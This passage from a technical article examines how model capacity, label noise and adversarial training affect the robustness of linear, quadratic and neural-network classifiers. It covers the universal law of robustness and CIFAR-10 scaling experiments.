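In high dimension, however, fitting wrong labels usually makes both models vulnerable by steepening their slopes, and an attacker can exploit this before reaching a mislabelled sample. For example, if 1,000 samples each have 100 standard Gaussian features and a true label of −1, but 10 per cent are labelled +1, the nearest mislabelled sample is typically about 12 away from a new input. This is more than the typical input length of 10.

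The linear model fitted by least squares has a score of about −0.6 at the mislabelled samples, so it gives the right answer at practically all of them. But it also fits some of the noise, which gives it a slope of about 0.20. A typical score is −0.8, so the decision boundary is only about 4 away.

The quadratic model can fit all 1,000 labels in many ways. I take the fit with the smallest weights on the uncorrelated functions used earlier, not counting the constant term. A rough calculation gives it a slope of about 0.41 and a distance to the boundary of about 2. This makes it about twice as easy to fool as the linear model here, mainly because its slope is steeper. An attacker needs to move an input only a sixth of the way to the nearest wrongly labeled point.

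## Do extra parameters make a model that fits noise rougher or smoother?

Extra parameters make a model that fits noise rougher until it has about as many coefficients as training samples, and smoother after that. With 100 inputs and 1,000 samples, the linear model has far fewer coefficients than samples and the quadratic model has far more. In the last example, the quadratic fit was about twice as steep as the linear one, but a model with 1,000 coefficients would have been far steeper than either.

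### The peak at the interpolation point

The formula for fitted noise used earlier assumes many more samples than coefficients, so it shows only the rising side. To see the other side, take 1,000 samples with 100 standard Gaussian inputs and labels that are pure noise of variance 1. Least squares may use p of the quadratic model's uncorrelated functions. If p exceeds n, many combinations fit every label, and we take the one with the smallest weights. If the functions behaved like independent Gaussian variables, the squared length of the weight vector would average

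p/(n − p − 1) for p < n, and n/(p − n − 1) for p > n.

Each first-degree function contributes a mean squared gradient of 1 and each second-degree function 2, which gives these rough slopes:

| Functions used | Coefficients p | Share of noise fitted | Root-mean-square slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only (linear model) | 100 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Plus all squares | 200 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Plus 700 cross terms | 900 | 90% | 4.1 |
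| Plus 1,000 cross terms | 1,200 | 100% | 3.1 |
| Plus 1,800 cross terms | 2,000 | 100% | 1.4 |
| Plus all 4,950 cross terms (quadratic model) | 5,150 | 100% | 0.69 |

A small example shows why the slope peaks where p equals n, the interpolation point. Suppose the model f(x) = bx is fitted to a single sample with x = 0.1 and a noisy label of 1. Only b = 10 fits, which is a steep slope. Adding a second sample at x = 1 with label −1 makes an exact fit impossible, and least squares gives b ≈ −0.89. Giving the original sample a second coordinate of 1 instead also lowers the slope, because a weight vector of length 0.995 can then fit the label. At the interpolation point, only one set of weights fits all the noise. Some combination of functions then barely varies over the training inputs, so fitting noise with it requires a very large weight.

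Because of the peak, more data can make the quadratic model steeper. With all 5,150 functions, the rough slope is 0.69 with 1,000 samples, about 8 with 5,000 and 1.45 with 10,000. It falls back to 0.69 only at about 26,500 samples.

The fit past the peak is flatter but inaccurate. If the labels also contain a true signal, the smallest-weight fit recovers on average only n/p of each true coefficient, which is 19 per cent for the quadratic model with 1,000 samples. The missing 81 per cent enlarges the residuals that an attacker can exploit.

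### The universal law of robustness

The table describes one family of models and one way of fitting them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit for any fitting method and almost any kind of model with p parameters. If the model fits n noisy labels to below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nm/p).

The Lipschitz constant is the model's steepest slope, the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. The formula applies to inputs of length about 1. Inputs with variance 1 per coordinate are √m times as long, so all slopes are √m times smaller and the bound becomes √(n/p).

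Fitting below the noise level means that the mean squared training error is σ_ξ² − Δ for some positive Δ. The full bound multiplies √(nm/p) by Δ/σ_ξ and divides it by the root of a logarithmic factor. It relies on these assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs don't fully determine them.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and m, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly at every input.
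- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by more than t with a probability of at most 2exp(−mt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the last condition, as do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that don't satisfy this condition.

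The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. Suppose m = 100, c = 1 and L = 1. By isoperimetry, the function's values rarely differ from their mean by more than a few tenths. At least one of the two labels is 1 or more away from that mean, and the chance that the function reaches this label at a given input is at most about 4 × 10⁻²². About half the samples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is at most of order exp(−nm/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

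A model class contains infinitely many functions, but functions with nearly equal parameters are nearly equal everywhere, so a grid of about exp(p) functions (again up to logarithms in the exponent) represents the whole class. The chance that any of them fits is at most the number of functions times the chance that a given one fits, or exp(p − nm/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least of order nm/p.

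For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke first show that a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels. They then use the same argument to limit that correlation. The proof doesn't apply to a model whose training error stays at the noise level, and they suggest stopping training there to avoid the tradeoff.

The bound is close to the best possible. In high dimension, random inputs of length 1 are more than 1 apart, so a model can place a separate bump of radius 1 and the right height on each sample. This fits every label with a slope that doesn't grow with n or m, and storing the samples takes n(m + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, the model can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of √(p/(nm)), so the bumps have to be √(nm/p) times as steep.

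The law bounds only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that some functions fit all the labels with an exponentially small mean squared gradient. Comparing linear and quadratic models at a typical input therefore requires calculating the slope separately for each.

The limit on parameter size is also essential. Without it, the number of parameters would mean nothing, because a single real number with enough digits can encode an entire function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of up to 2ᵐ/100 random labels. Its Lipschitz constant is only of order m^(3/2).

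They also compare the law with earlier experiments on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, but stress that the comparison is speculative. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law implies that smooth fitting needs roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until about three million.

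### From two-layer networks to quadratic models

The law grew out of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020). A network with one hidden layer of k units has about km parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/k). They conjectured that every such network needs a slope of at least this order to fit random labels, however large its weights. About n/m units are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about n units, which is m times as many.

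One unit per sample is also enough. On the unit sphere, the function 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the sample xᵢ and 0 at all the others, because random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. A sum of n such functions with the right signs fits every label with a slope of at most 10. For intermediate widths, Bubeck and colleagues construct networks with a slope of order n log(m)/k, which falls with width but stays above the conjectured √(n/k).

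They prove the lower bound for some kinds of units, including those that square a weighted sum of the inputs. A network of k such units without constants computes xᵀAx, where A has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. If it fits random labels yᵢ = ±1 exactly, then each yᵢ · xᵢᵀAxᵢ equals 1. Adding these up over the samples gives

n = trace(AΩ), where Ω = Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

The trace is at most ‖Ω‖ times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A, and that sum is at most k‖A‖. Because the labels are random, the terms of Ω largely cancel, and ‖Ω‖ is only of order √(n/m). Therefore

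‖A‖ ≥ c√(nm)/k

for some constant c. The steepest slope on the unit sphere is 2‖A‖, so this limits the Lipschitz constant. For k = m it gives √(n/m), the same order as the universal law with the quadratic model's roughly m²/2 parameters. For smaller k it is stricter than the conjecture by a factor of √(m/k). A quadratic with few directions of curvature therefore has to bend especially sharply to fit noise.

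A separate theorem by Bubeck and colleagues covers general quadratic models, which also have a linear term. For polynomials of degree q, the steepest slope on the unit ball is at least of order √(n/m^(q−1)), which is √n for linear models and √(n/m) for quadratic ones. Each extra degree lowers the bound by a factor of √m.

A simple formula nearly reaches the quadratic bound. The function Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)² has one squared term per sample and is still a quadratic form in m inputs. At each training input, that sample's term contributes the right label, and the other terms add an error of order √(n)/m. By direct calculation, this error is typically about 0.54 for m = 100 and n = 1,000, so the formula gets most of the signs right without any training.

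Bubeck and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with k units to fit random labels on n samples, with n between 100 and 2,000, and measured the steepest gradient among 1,000 random inputs. It rose roughly in proportion to √(n/k). In a second experiment with 10,000 samples, they varied the dimension m from 10 to 5,000. The steepest gradient stayed roughly constant with one unit per sample, but grew in proportion to √m with 10n/m units. These values may be too low because random inputs can miss a network's steepest point.

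The universal law requires bounded weights, but the full conjecture places no limit on them. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proves the conjecture for bounded weights. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) claims a proof without that restriction for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, up to a logarithmic factor.

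The new proof uses the kinks of such units, where their slope jumps. Kinks on different planes can't cancel each other, so a network with Lipschitz constant L can't have a kink where its slope changes by more than 2L. This limits the effective weights even if the original ones are huge. Squared units have no kinks, so the argument doesn't extend to quadratic models, but the trace argument above covers them.

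### What the law implies for 100 inputs and 1,000 samples

The quadratic model has enough coefficients to fit 1,000 generic noisy labels exactly, but the linear model does not. A quadratic model's slope grows without limit far from the origin, so its Lipschitz constant over all inputs is infinite. To apply the law, we restrict the inputs to a sphere whose radius is their typical length, which is 10 for inputs of variance 1. On this sphere the squared inputs add up to a constant, which leaves p = 5,150 independent coefficients, including the constant term.

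For noise of variance 1 and an exact fit, the law's √(n/p) is √(1,000/5,150) ≈ 0.44. The smallest-weight fit has a root-mean-square slope of about 0.69, and its steepest slope on the sphere is about 1.4 according to a random-matrix estimate. The same kind of estimate shows that no quadratic that fits all 1,000 labels has a root-mean-square slope noticeably below 0.69. The law's value is the right order of magnitude but too low, even for the root-mean-square slope.

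For the linear model, Δ is about 0.1, and Δ√(n/p) is 0.32, close to the actual slope of 0.33. The linear model is flatter than the quadratic one because it fits only a tenth of the noise. The quadratic model could be even flatter than the linear one if it also fit only a tenth of the noise.

The law's constants are the main reason to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bubeck and Sellke's formal theorem requires about 51,000 samples for 95 per cent confidence, even with an exact fit and noise of variance 1. Their simpler version for finite classes has a factor of 1/100, which would lower the bound for inputs of length 1 from 4.4 to 0.044 before logarithms reduce it further. The proven bound is therefore trivial at this sample size, because two such inputs with opposite labels are typically about 1.4 apart, and fitting both already requires a slope of about 1.4.

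*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with different explicit constants and extends it to other kinds of data. Its version of the original law has a factor of 1/512 and still needs about 24,000 samples in this case.

The trace argument gives a better bound because it applies only to quadratics. For 1,000 input vectors of norm 1 in 100 dimensions, a random-matrix estimate gives ‖Ω‖ ≈ 6.6. A pure quadratic form that fits every label must then have ‖A‖ of at least 1,000/(100 × 6.6) ≈ 1.5. When each input coordinate is rescaled to variance 1, the steepest slope is at least 0.30. This bound is nontrivial, but it is less than half the average slope from the direct calculation.

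The law also indicates that a really smooth fit would take at least nm = 100,000 coefficients, about twenty times as many as the quadratic model has. A cubic model of 100 inputs exceeds this threshold, with 176,850 coefficients, not counting the constant. By the same rough calculation as in the table, its smallest-weight fit has a root-mean-square slope of about 0.13. This is flatter than the linear model that fits a tenth of the noise, even though the cubic model fits all of it. But the cubic model recovers only about 0.6 per cent of a true signal, so it predicts almost nothing away from the training samples.

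### Average slopes when networks memorise noise

*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) proves lower bounds on the root-mean-square size of the gradient, rather than its maximum size. The bounds apply to models that memorise, meaning their training error is at most half the lowest possible test error. The inputs lie on the unit sphere, and the gradient is measured only along the sphere's surface.

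The networks have one hidden layer of k units. In a random-feature model, the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. A neural tangent model replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights, so training changes the hidden weights but the model remains linear in those changes. Both amount to linear regression on fixed functions of the input, like the quadratic model. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

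| Model | Conditions | Root-mean-square gradient, at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large n and m | √n |
| Random features or neural tangent, infinite width | n below m | √n |
| Random features, finite width | k proportional to m | √n |
| Neural tangent, finite width | k proportional to m | √(n/k) |

The bounds apply to functions that regression on the training samples can produce, with or without regularisation. In several cases, including linear models and random features with ReLU units, the fit with the smallest weights reaches the bound. A more general bound allows any hidden weights. The gradient is then at least of order √(nm/k), divided by a factor that is large when the hidden units respond very unevenly to different inputs.

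For finite widths, these results agree with the universal law when it counts only trained parameters. A random-feature model trains k weights, so the law gives √(nm/k), which is of order √n when k is proportional to m. A neural tangent model trains km weights, so the law gives √(n/k). The law concerns only the steepest gradient, but these results show that the typical gradient in such models is of the same order.

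Extra parameters alone don't make the fit smooth. An infinitely wide model has enough of them to fit the labels with a separate bump for each sample, which would keep the slope from growing with n. Yet training gives the infinitely wide models in the table slopes of order √n, the same as a linear model. When there are fewer samples than input dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and for such inputs the regression behaves almost like a linear one. Dohmatob concludes that regularisation should set the balance between fit and robustness.

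Simulations supported the bounds and also revealed multiple descent, in which the gradient of the smallest-weight fit rises to a peak and falls more than once. Dohmatob reports that this is the first time the pattern has been observed for robustness. One peak occurs because the output weights of a random-feature model diverge at the interpolation point, where the number of samples, n, equals the number of hidden units. Further peaks are plausible if some functions have a much larger scale than others. Least squares then relies mainly on the large functions, and once n reaches their number, which happens before it reaches the total, there are too few of them to fit additional samples.

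### Width without label noise

Width also affects slope when there is no noise to fit. Dohmatob and Bietti study this case with unlimited data and the target

f(x) = xᵀBx − trace(B),

where the m inputs are standard Gaussian and B has no negative eigenvalues. They compare fully trained networks of k squared units with random-feature and neural tangent models, as k and m grow in proportion. Their normalised measures are the test error relative to always predicting zero, and the mean squared gradient relative to that of the target.

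In the fully trained network, the two measures add up to one. The same holds for every least-squares fit by functions of this quadratic form. The mean squared gradient of such a function is twice its variance. Least squares splits the target into a fitted part and an uncorrelated remainder, so their variances add up to that of the target. The model therefore reproduces the same share of the target's mean squared gradient as it explains of the target's variance.

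Extra width makes these models steeper because they learn more of a curved truth. When B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the target curves equally in all directions, and the shares of the mean squared gradient are:

| Hidden units | Fully trained | Random features | Neural tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/2 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| m | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2m | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The random features here are squares of weighted sums whose weights have equal variance in every direction. With ρ = k/m, their share is α²ρ/(1 + ρ). The alignment α measures how well the distribution of the hidden weights matches the target,

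α = trace(BΓ)/(‖B‖_F‖Γ‖_F),

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the hidden weights and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If Γ is a multiple of B, then α = 1 and a very wide network learns the whole target. Otherwise, it levels off at a gradient share of α² and a test error of 1 − α². In simulations with 450 inputs, Dohmatob and Bietti found that both measures followed the predicted curves for a matched and an unmatched Γ.

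Two of their published formulas conflict with this accounting. One is the corollary for squared random features, which would give a gradient share of α²ρ²/(2 + ρ)² when Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix. At ρ = α = 1 this share is one ninth, although the model explains half of the variance. Their more general theorem on random features gives the correct value of one half.

For the neural tangent model, they express the gradient share through β = trace(B)²/(m‖B‖²_F), which is 1 when B is a multiple of the identity matrix. The published share for ρ < 1 is (ρ + ρ²)/2 + (ρ − ρ²)β/2. The test error they use, (1 − ρ)²(1 − β) + (1 − ρ)β, implies a different one:

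2ρ − ρ² − β(ρ − ρ²).

Both formulas reduce to ρ at β = 1, the only value used in the paper's neural tangent simulations. At ρ = 0.5 and β close to zero, the published formula gives 0.375, but the model explains 75 per cent of the variance and must have 75 per cent of the mean squared gradient.

Dohmatob and Bietti also consider a neural tangent model that keeps the function computed by the untrained network as a fixed starting term. They conclude that this term leaves the test error unchanged but adds its own mean squared gradient to the model's, and their simulations with a million samples show a steeper network when the starting weights are large. For a fully optimised model, these conclusions contradict each other. The starting function is a combination of the functions that the model can fit, so least squares can fully cancel it. The best fit is unique, so any model with the same minimal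 test error must have the same gradient. Random starting weights can make the model steeper only if training fails to remove the starting function, for example because it stops early or because the data never vary in some directions.

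## Do experiments with larger models and gradient penalties bear the theory out?

Experiments partly support the theory. Under adversarial training, larger networks lose less accuracy on unperturbed data and keep more of it under attack, as expected if extra capacity removes misfit. Evidence on ordinary training is much weaker, because an attacker with the usual perturbation budget can fool an ordinarily trained network on practically every image. Direct calculation shows that penalising the input gradient helps the linear and quadratic models. On images, gradient penalties have at best matched adversarial training, and a small measured gradient can misleadingly suggest robustness.

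Most of these experiments use neural networks and CIFAR-10. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 of the pixel range, about 3 per cent. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by that amount gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient and pulls the result back inside the budget. AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

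### Capacity under ordinary training

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, varied both network capacity and training method. For handwritten digits, they started with a tiny convolutional network and kept doubling its size. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one with layers ten times as wide. They trained the networks on unperturbed images, or on images perturbed with either the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or PGD.

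After ordinary training, larger networks withstood FGSM better, especially at small budgets. But FGSM is a weak attack, because it relies on the gradient at a single point. In a second experiment, the perturbed images came from an independently trained copy of the same network, and the wide network did worse after ordinary training. With FGSM perturbations of 8/255, it classified only 21.3 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 32.9 per cent for the standard network. After PGD training, the wide network did better, with 67.0 per cent compared with 60.2 per cent. Wide networks may simply resemble their copies more closely after ordinary training, which would make this attack more effective even if their input gradients were no larger.

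Stronger attacks at this budget can't rank ordinarily trained networks. The April 2026 version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.0 per cent under AutoAttack. If every network scores close to zero, the scores can't show the effect of capacity. A useful test would need to use smaller budgets or measure the distance to the decision boundary, as Fawzi and colleagues did in their experiments.

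### Linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues compared linear and quadratic classifiers. The quadratic classifier was more robust on digits and slightly less robust on photographs. They kept the training set for each task fixed, so their results don't show how fitted label noise depends on sample size. Testing this would require training linear and quadratic models on the same data at several sample sizes and noise levels, with regularisation tuned separately for each.

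Networks can also use quadratic units. Fan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned*, study a neuron that computes

(w₁ᵀx + b₁)(w₂ᵀx + b₂) + w₃ᵀ(x²) + b₃,

where x² stands for the vector of squared coordinates, and then applies a ReLU. With 100 inputs it has 303 parameters, compared with 5,151 for the full quadratic model with a constant. A single product of this kind is enough for the robust classifier in the four-pixel example, (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

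Fan and colleagues ask whether quadratic networks do better only because they have more parameters. They prove that such networks can approximate certain functions with fewer parameters than conventional ones, and find them especially efficient at outlining cells and leaves, which have round shapes. These results don't show that the networks withstand attacks, but the earlier formula for label noise suggests an advantage over the full quadratic model. If we fix w₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the neuron's input to the ReLU contains only linear and squared terms. With 100 inputs, 100,000 samples and unit variances, this model's noise slope is about 0.055, compared with 0.319 when all the cross terms are included.

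### Capacity under adversarial training

Capacity matters under PGD training. The smallest digit networks that Madry and colleagues trained this way gave every image the same answer, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3 per cent accuracy on clean images and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 95.2 per cent on clean images after ordinary training. They argue that PGD training needs more capacity because the decision boundary has to go around a small cube at every training image instead of a single point.

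The linear model suggests a second reason. In the running example, adversarial training shrinks the linear weights to zero when the residuals are large compared with the true slope. A small network leaves larger residuals, so flattening it reduces accuracy only a little further and removes much of the damage from the attack.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the effect of width in more detail. They trained 34-layer WideResNets, residual networks with an adjustable width factor, on CIFAR-10. They mainly used TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty, weighted by λ, on how much an attack changes the prediction. They attacked the networks with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The first three rows use the same λ for every width, and the last three use the best λ for each.

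| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Predictions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% |

Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that wider networks are more vulnerable at equal λ, but that column counts unchanged predictions even when they are wrong. At λ = 6, the narrowest network gave the same wrong answer before and after the attack on 21.5 per cent of images, and the widest on 13.1 per cent. This difference more than accounts for the narrow network's higher stability. Of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 63 per cent correctly afterwards, and the widest about 64 per cent.

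The result depends on the training method, however. Under a version of PGD training with the lowest penalty strength, the share of correct answers that survived attack fell from 62 per cent for the narrowest network to 59 per cent for the widest. Greater width made correct answers more fragile with this method but not with the other, although it raised accuracy under attack with both.

The same experiments test the prediction that adversarial training hurts a model class less when its misfit is smaller. Raising λ from 6 to 21 lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 percentage points at width 1, 5.2 at width 5 and 3.2 at width 10. With PGD training, doubling the penalty strength lowered it by 7.6, 2.3 and 0.2 points at the same widths. Wider models lost less accuracy, which matches the order the theory predicts for the linear and quadratic models when the truth is strongly curved, although strengthening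 the penalty is not quite the same as raising the perturbation budget.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also found that wider networks generally had steeper losses, measured by the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient along each training attack. They prove that the ℓ2 norm of this gradient is at most of order √(width × depth) for fully connected networks that stay near their starting weights. But an upper bound doesn't prove that the gradient grows, and the hidden widths cancel in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' calculation for standard starting weights. A steeper loss also doesn't have to mean more wrong answers, because the margin can grow with the gradient.

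### Scaling laws and the current leaders

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of network size and training data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, so that a network saw almost every image only once. The adversarial loss closely followed the formula

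A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first term roughly corresponds to misfit, the second to errors from limited data, and the third to loss that neither size nor data can remove.

With good synthetic images, the best way to use more computing power is to increase network size and data at about the same rate. The universal law of robustness also ties the number of parameters to the number of samples, but this agreement is weak evidence for the law. The law applies to models that fit label noise, and these networks could hardly memorise images that were used only once in training. Studies of ordinary language-model training have also found nearly the same proportions.

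A larger network can even be less robust if its size takes up too much of the available training compute. A network with 79 million parameters reached 93.11 per cent accuracy on clean images and 71.59 per cent under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, an earlier network with 267 million parameters reached 93.25 and 70.69 per cent. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 93.68 and 73.71 per cent, and it still led RobustBench in April 2026.

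Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a higher score that did not appear on that version of the leaderboard. They trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, with TRADES and 50 million synthetic images:

| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
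|---|---|---|---|
| Base size | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base size | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At equal training length, the larger network gained 0.9 points under attack, while training the smaller one three times as long gained 1.2. The best result combines both changes, so size alone can't explain it.

The formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent, however much computing power is used. Part of the reason is that a perturbation budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change what some images show. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong, and the researchers judged that 727 were no longer recognisable as their labelled class. If people classified all the other test images correctly,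 their average accuracy would be about 90.5 per cent. The usual assumption that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged therefore fails for some images.

CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is much harder. The top model on RobustBench has 75.22 per cent accuracy on clean images and 42.67 per cent under AutoAttack, while Wu, Song and colleagues report 82.45 and 44.07 per cent. Larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet, but larger language models are not consistently so, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

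### Effects that can pass for capacity

Training data can matter more than network size. RobustBench lists four networks that one group trained with the same method and a million synthetic images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.75% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.64% |

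The numbers in the WideResNet names are the depth and the width factor. Accuracy under attack rises by eight points from the smallest network to the largest, with nearly all of the gain coming before the last increase in size. WideResNet-70-16 also appears in entries with other training data, where its accuracy under attack ranges from 57.20 per cent without extra data to 70.69 per cent with 50 million synthetic images. These entries also differ in training method, so not all of the difference comes from the data.

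Wu, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of synthetic data more cleanly by training the same base-size transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real images, the model reached 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent under a 40-step PGD attack. Using nine generated images for every real one raised these figures to 94.4 and 73.8 per cent.

More data also limits how much an adversarially trained network overfits. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) varied network size and the number of training images. On most versions of the handwritten digits, adding images lowered accuracy under attack on the training set and raised it on the test set. Enlarging the network stopped helping beyond a certain point. On versions of CIFAR-10, larger PGD-trained networks kept getting more accurate on attacked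 training images.

The choice of attack can change which network looks best. At λ = 6, the widest network of Wu, Chen and colleagues is slightly less robust than the one half as wide under PGD. Three other attacks reverse the order:

| Attack | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| C&W, which attacks the margin between classes | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| FAB, which searches for the shortest perturbation | 52.1% | 52.7% |
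| Square, which uses only the network's outputs | 56.8% | 57.6% |

The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. The finding that width can lower overall robustness at a fixed λ therefore holds under only one attack, but on CIFAR-10 wide networks need a larger λ under the other three attacks too.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on coefficients

For a linear model, adversarial training is a penalty on coefficient size. Averaging the exact attacked loss over the training samples gives

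mean of r² + 2ε‖β‖\* × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖β‖\*².

The middle term penalises ‖β‖\* in proportion to the average residual. For an ℓ∞ attack it penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, as the lasso does, and for an ℓ2 attack it penalises their ℓ2 norm, as ridge regression does.

Ribeiro and colleagues identify a case in which the correspondence is exact. Suppose every label is positive, each input coordinate averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label. Then |r| = r, and the average residual equals the average label ȳ. The attacked loss becomes

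mean of r² + (ε‖β‖\* + ȳ)² − ȳ².

The last two terms depend only on the size of the weights and grow with it. Each ε therefore gives the same solution as lasso or ridge regression with some penalty strength.

The comparison used data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten inputs such as age, body mass index and blood measurements. As the penalty increased, the weights under ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost exactly the same paths as the lasso weights. The paths under ℓ2 adversarial training resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget set all the weights to exactly zero, which ridge regression never does.

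Adversarial training has an advantage over the lasso because a suitable ε doesn't depend on the amount of label noise. The lasso needs a larger penalty when labels are noisier, so the noise has to be estimated first. In adversarial training, the penalty depends on the residuals, so it adjusts to the noise automatically. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, an ε set from the inputs alone did about as well as a lasso penalty chosen by cross-validation.

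### Why a small budget can leave all the noise in place

When a model has more coefficients than samples, weak adversarial training may not reduce how much noise the model fits. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every ε up to a positive threshold, adversarial training of a linear model returns the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖\*. The lasso and ridge regression, by contrast, approach exact fits only as their penalties go to zero.

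Suppose there is one sample, with an input x of length 1 and a label of 1, and the weights are ax. Adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack minimises the square of |1 − a| + ε|a|. For ε below 1, the minimum is at a = 1, which fits the label exactly. For ε above 1, it jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression instead minimises (1 − a)² + λa², so a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly as λ grows. The two behave differently because |1 − a| has a kink at a = 1, so a small residual raises the adversarial loss in proportion to its size, but raises the squared error in ridge regression only by its square.

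In simulations with 60 samples and 200 inputs, the training error of adversarially trained models dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. For n samples and a much larger number m of independent Gaussian inputs, the ℓ2 threshold is, by a rough calculation, √(m/n) divided by the ratio of the largest label to a typical one. With 60 samples and 6,000 inputs, the threshold is about 4, or 5 per cent of the typical length of an input vector, which is larger than many attacks of practical interest.

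The same argument applies to the quadratic model with 100 inputs and 1,000 samples. To first order, the attacked loss at each sample is (|r| + ε‖β + 2Ax‖)². Moving away from an exact fit raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε|r|, while the flatter slope lowers it only by an amount proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, adversarial training therefore still fits every noisy label, provided the gradient is nonzero at all the training inputs. It yields the exact fit with the smallest mean squared gradient at those inputs. This is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. With 100,000 samples, by contrast, even weak adversarial training removes some fitted noise.

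As in Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, an exact fit can still become more robust as inputs are added, provided the penalty matches the attack. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold also grew relative to the typical input length as they increased the ratio of inputs to samples. The training budget that gave the lowest error under attack sometimes differed from the attack's budget.

### Training on noisy inputs

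Adding random noise to the training inputs is a cheaper way to flatten a model, because it needs no attack. Let the noise δ have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance s². For a quadratic model with residual r at the original input, the prediction at the noisy input changes by

(β + 2Ax)ᵀδ + δᵀAδ.

The first term has mean zero and variance s²‖β + 2Ax‖². The second has mean s²·trace(A) and variance 2s⁴‖A‖²_F, where ‖A‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two terms are uncorrelated, because their product contains only odd powers of δ. The expected squared loss is therefore exactly

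(r − s²·trace(A))² + s²‖β + 2Ax‖² + 2s⁴‖A‖²_F.

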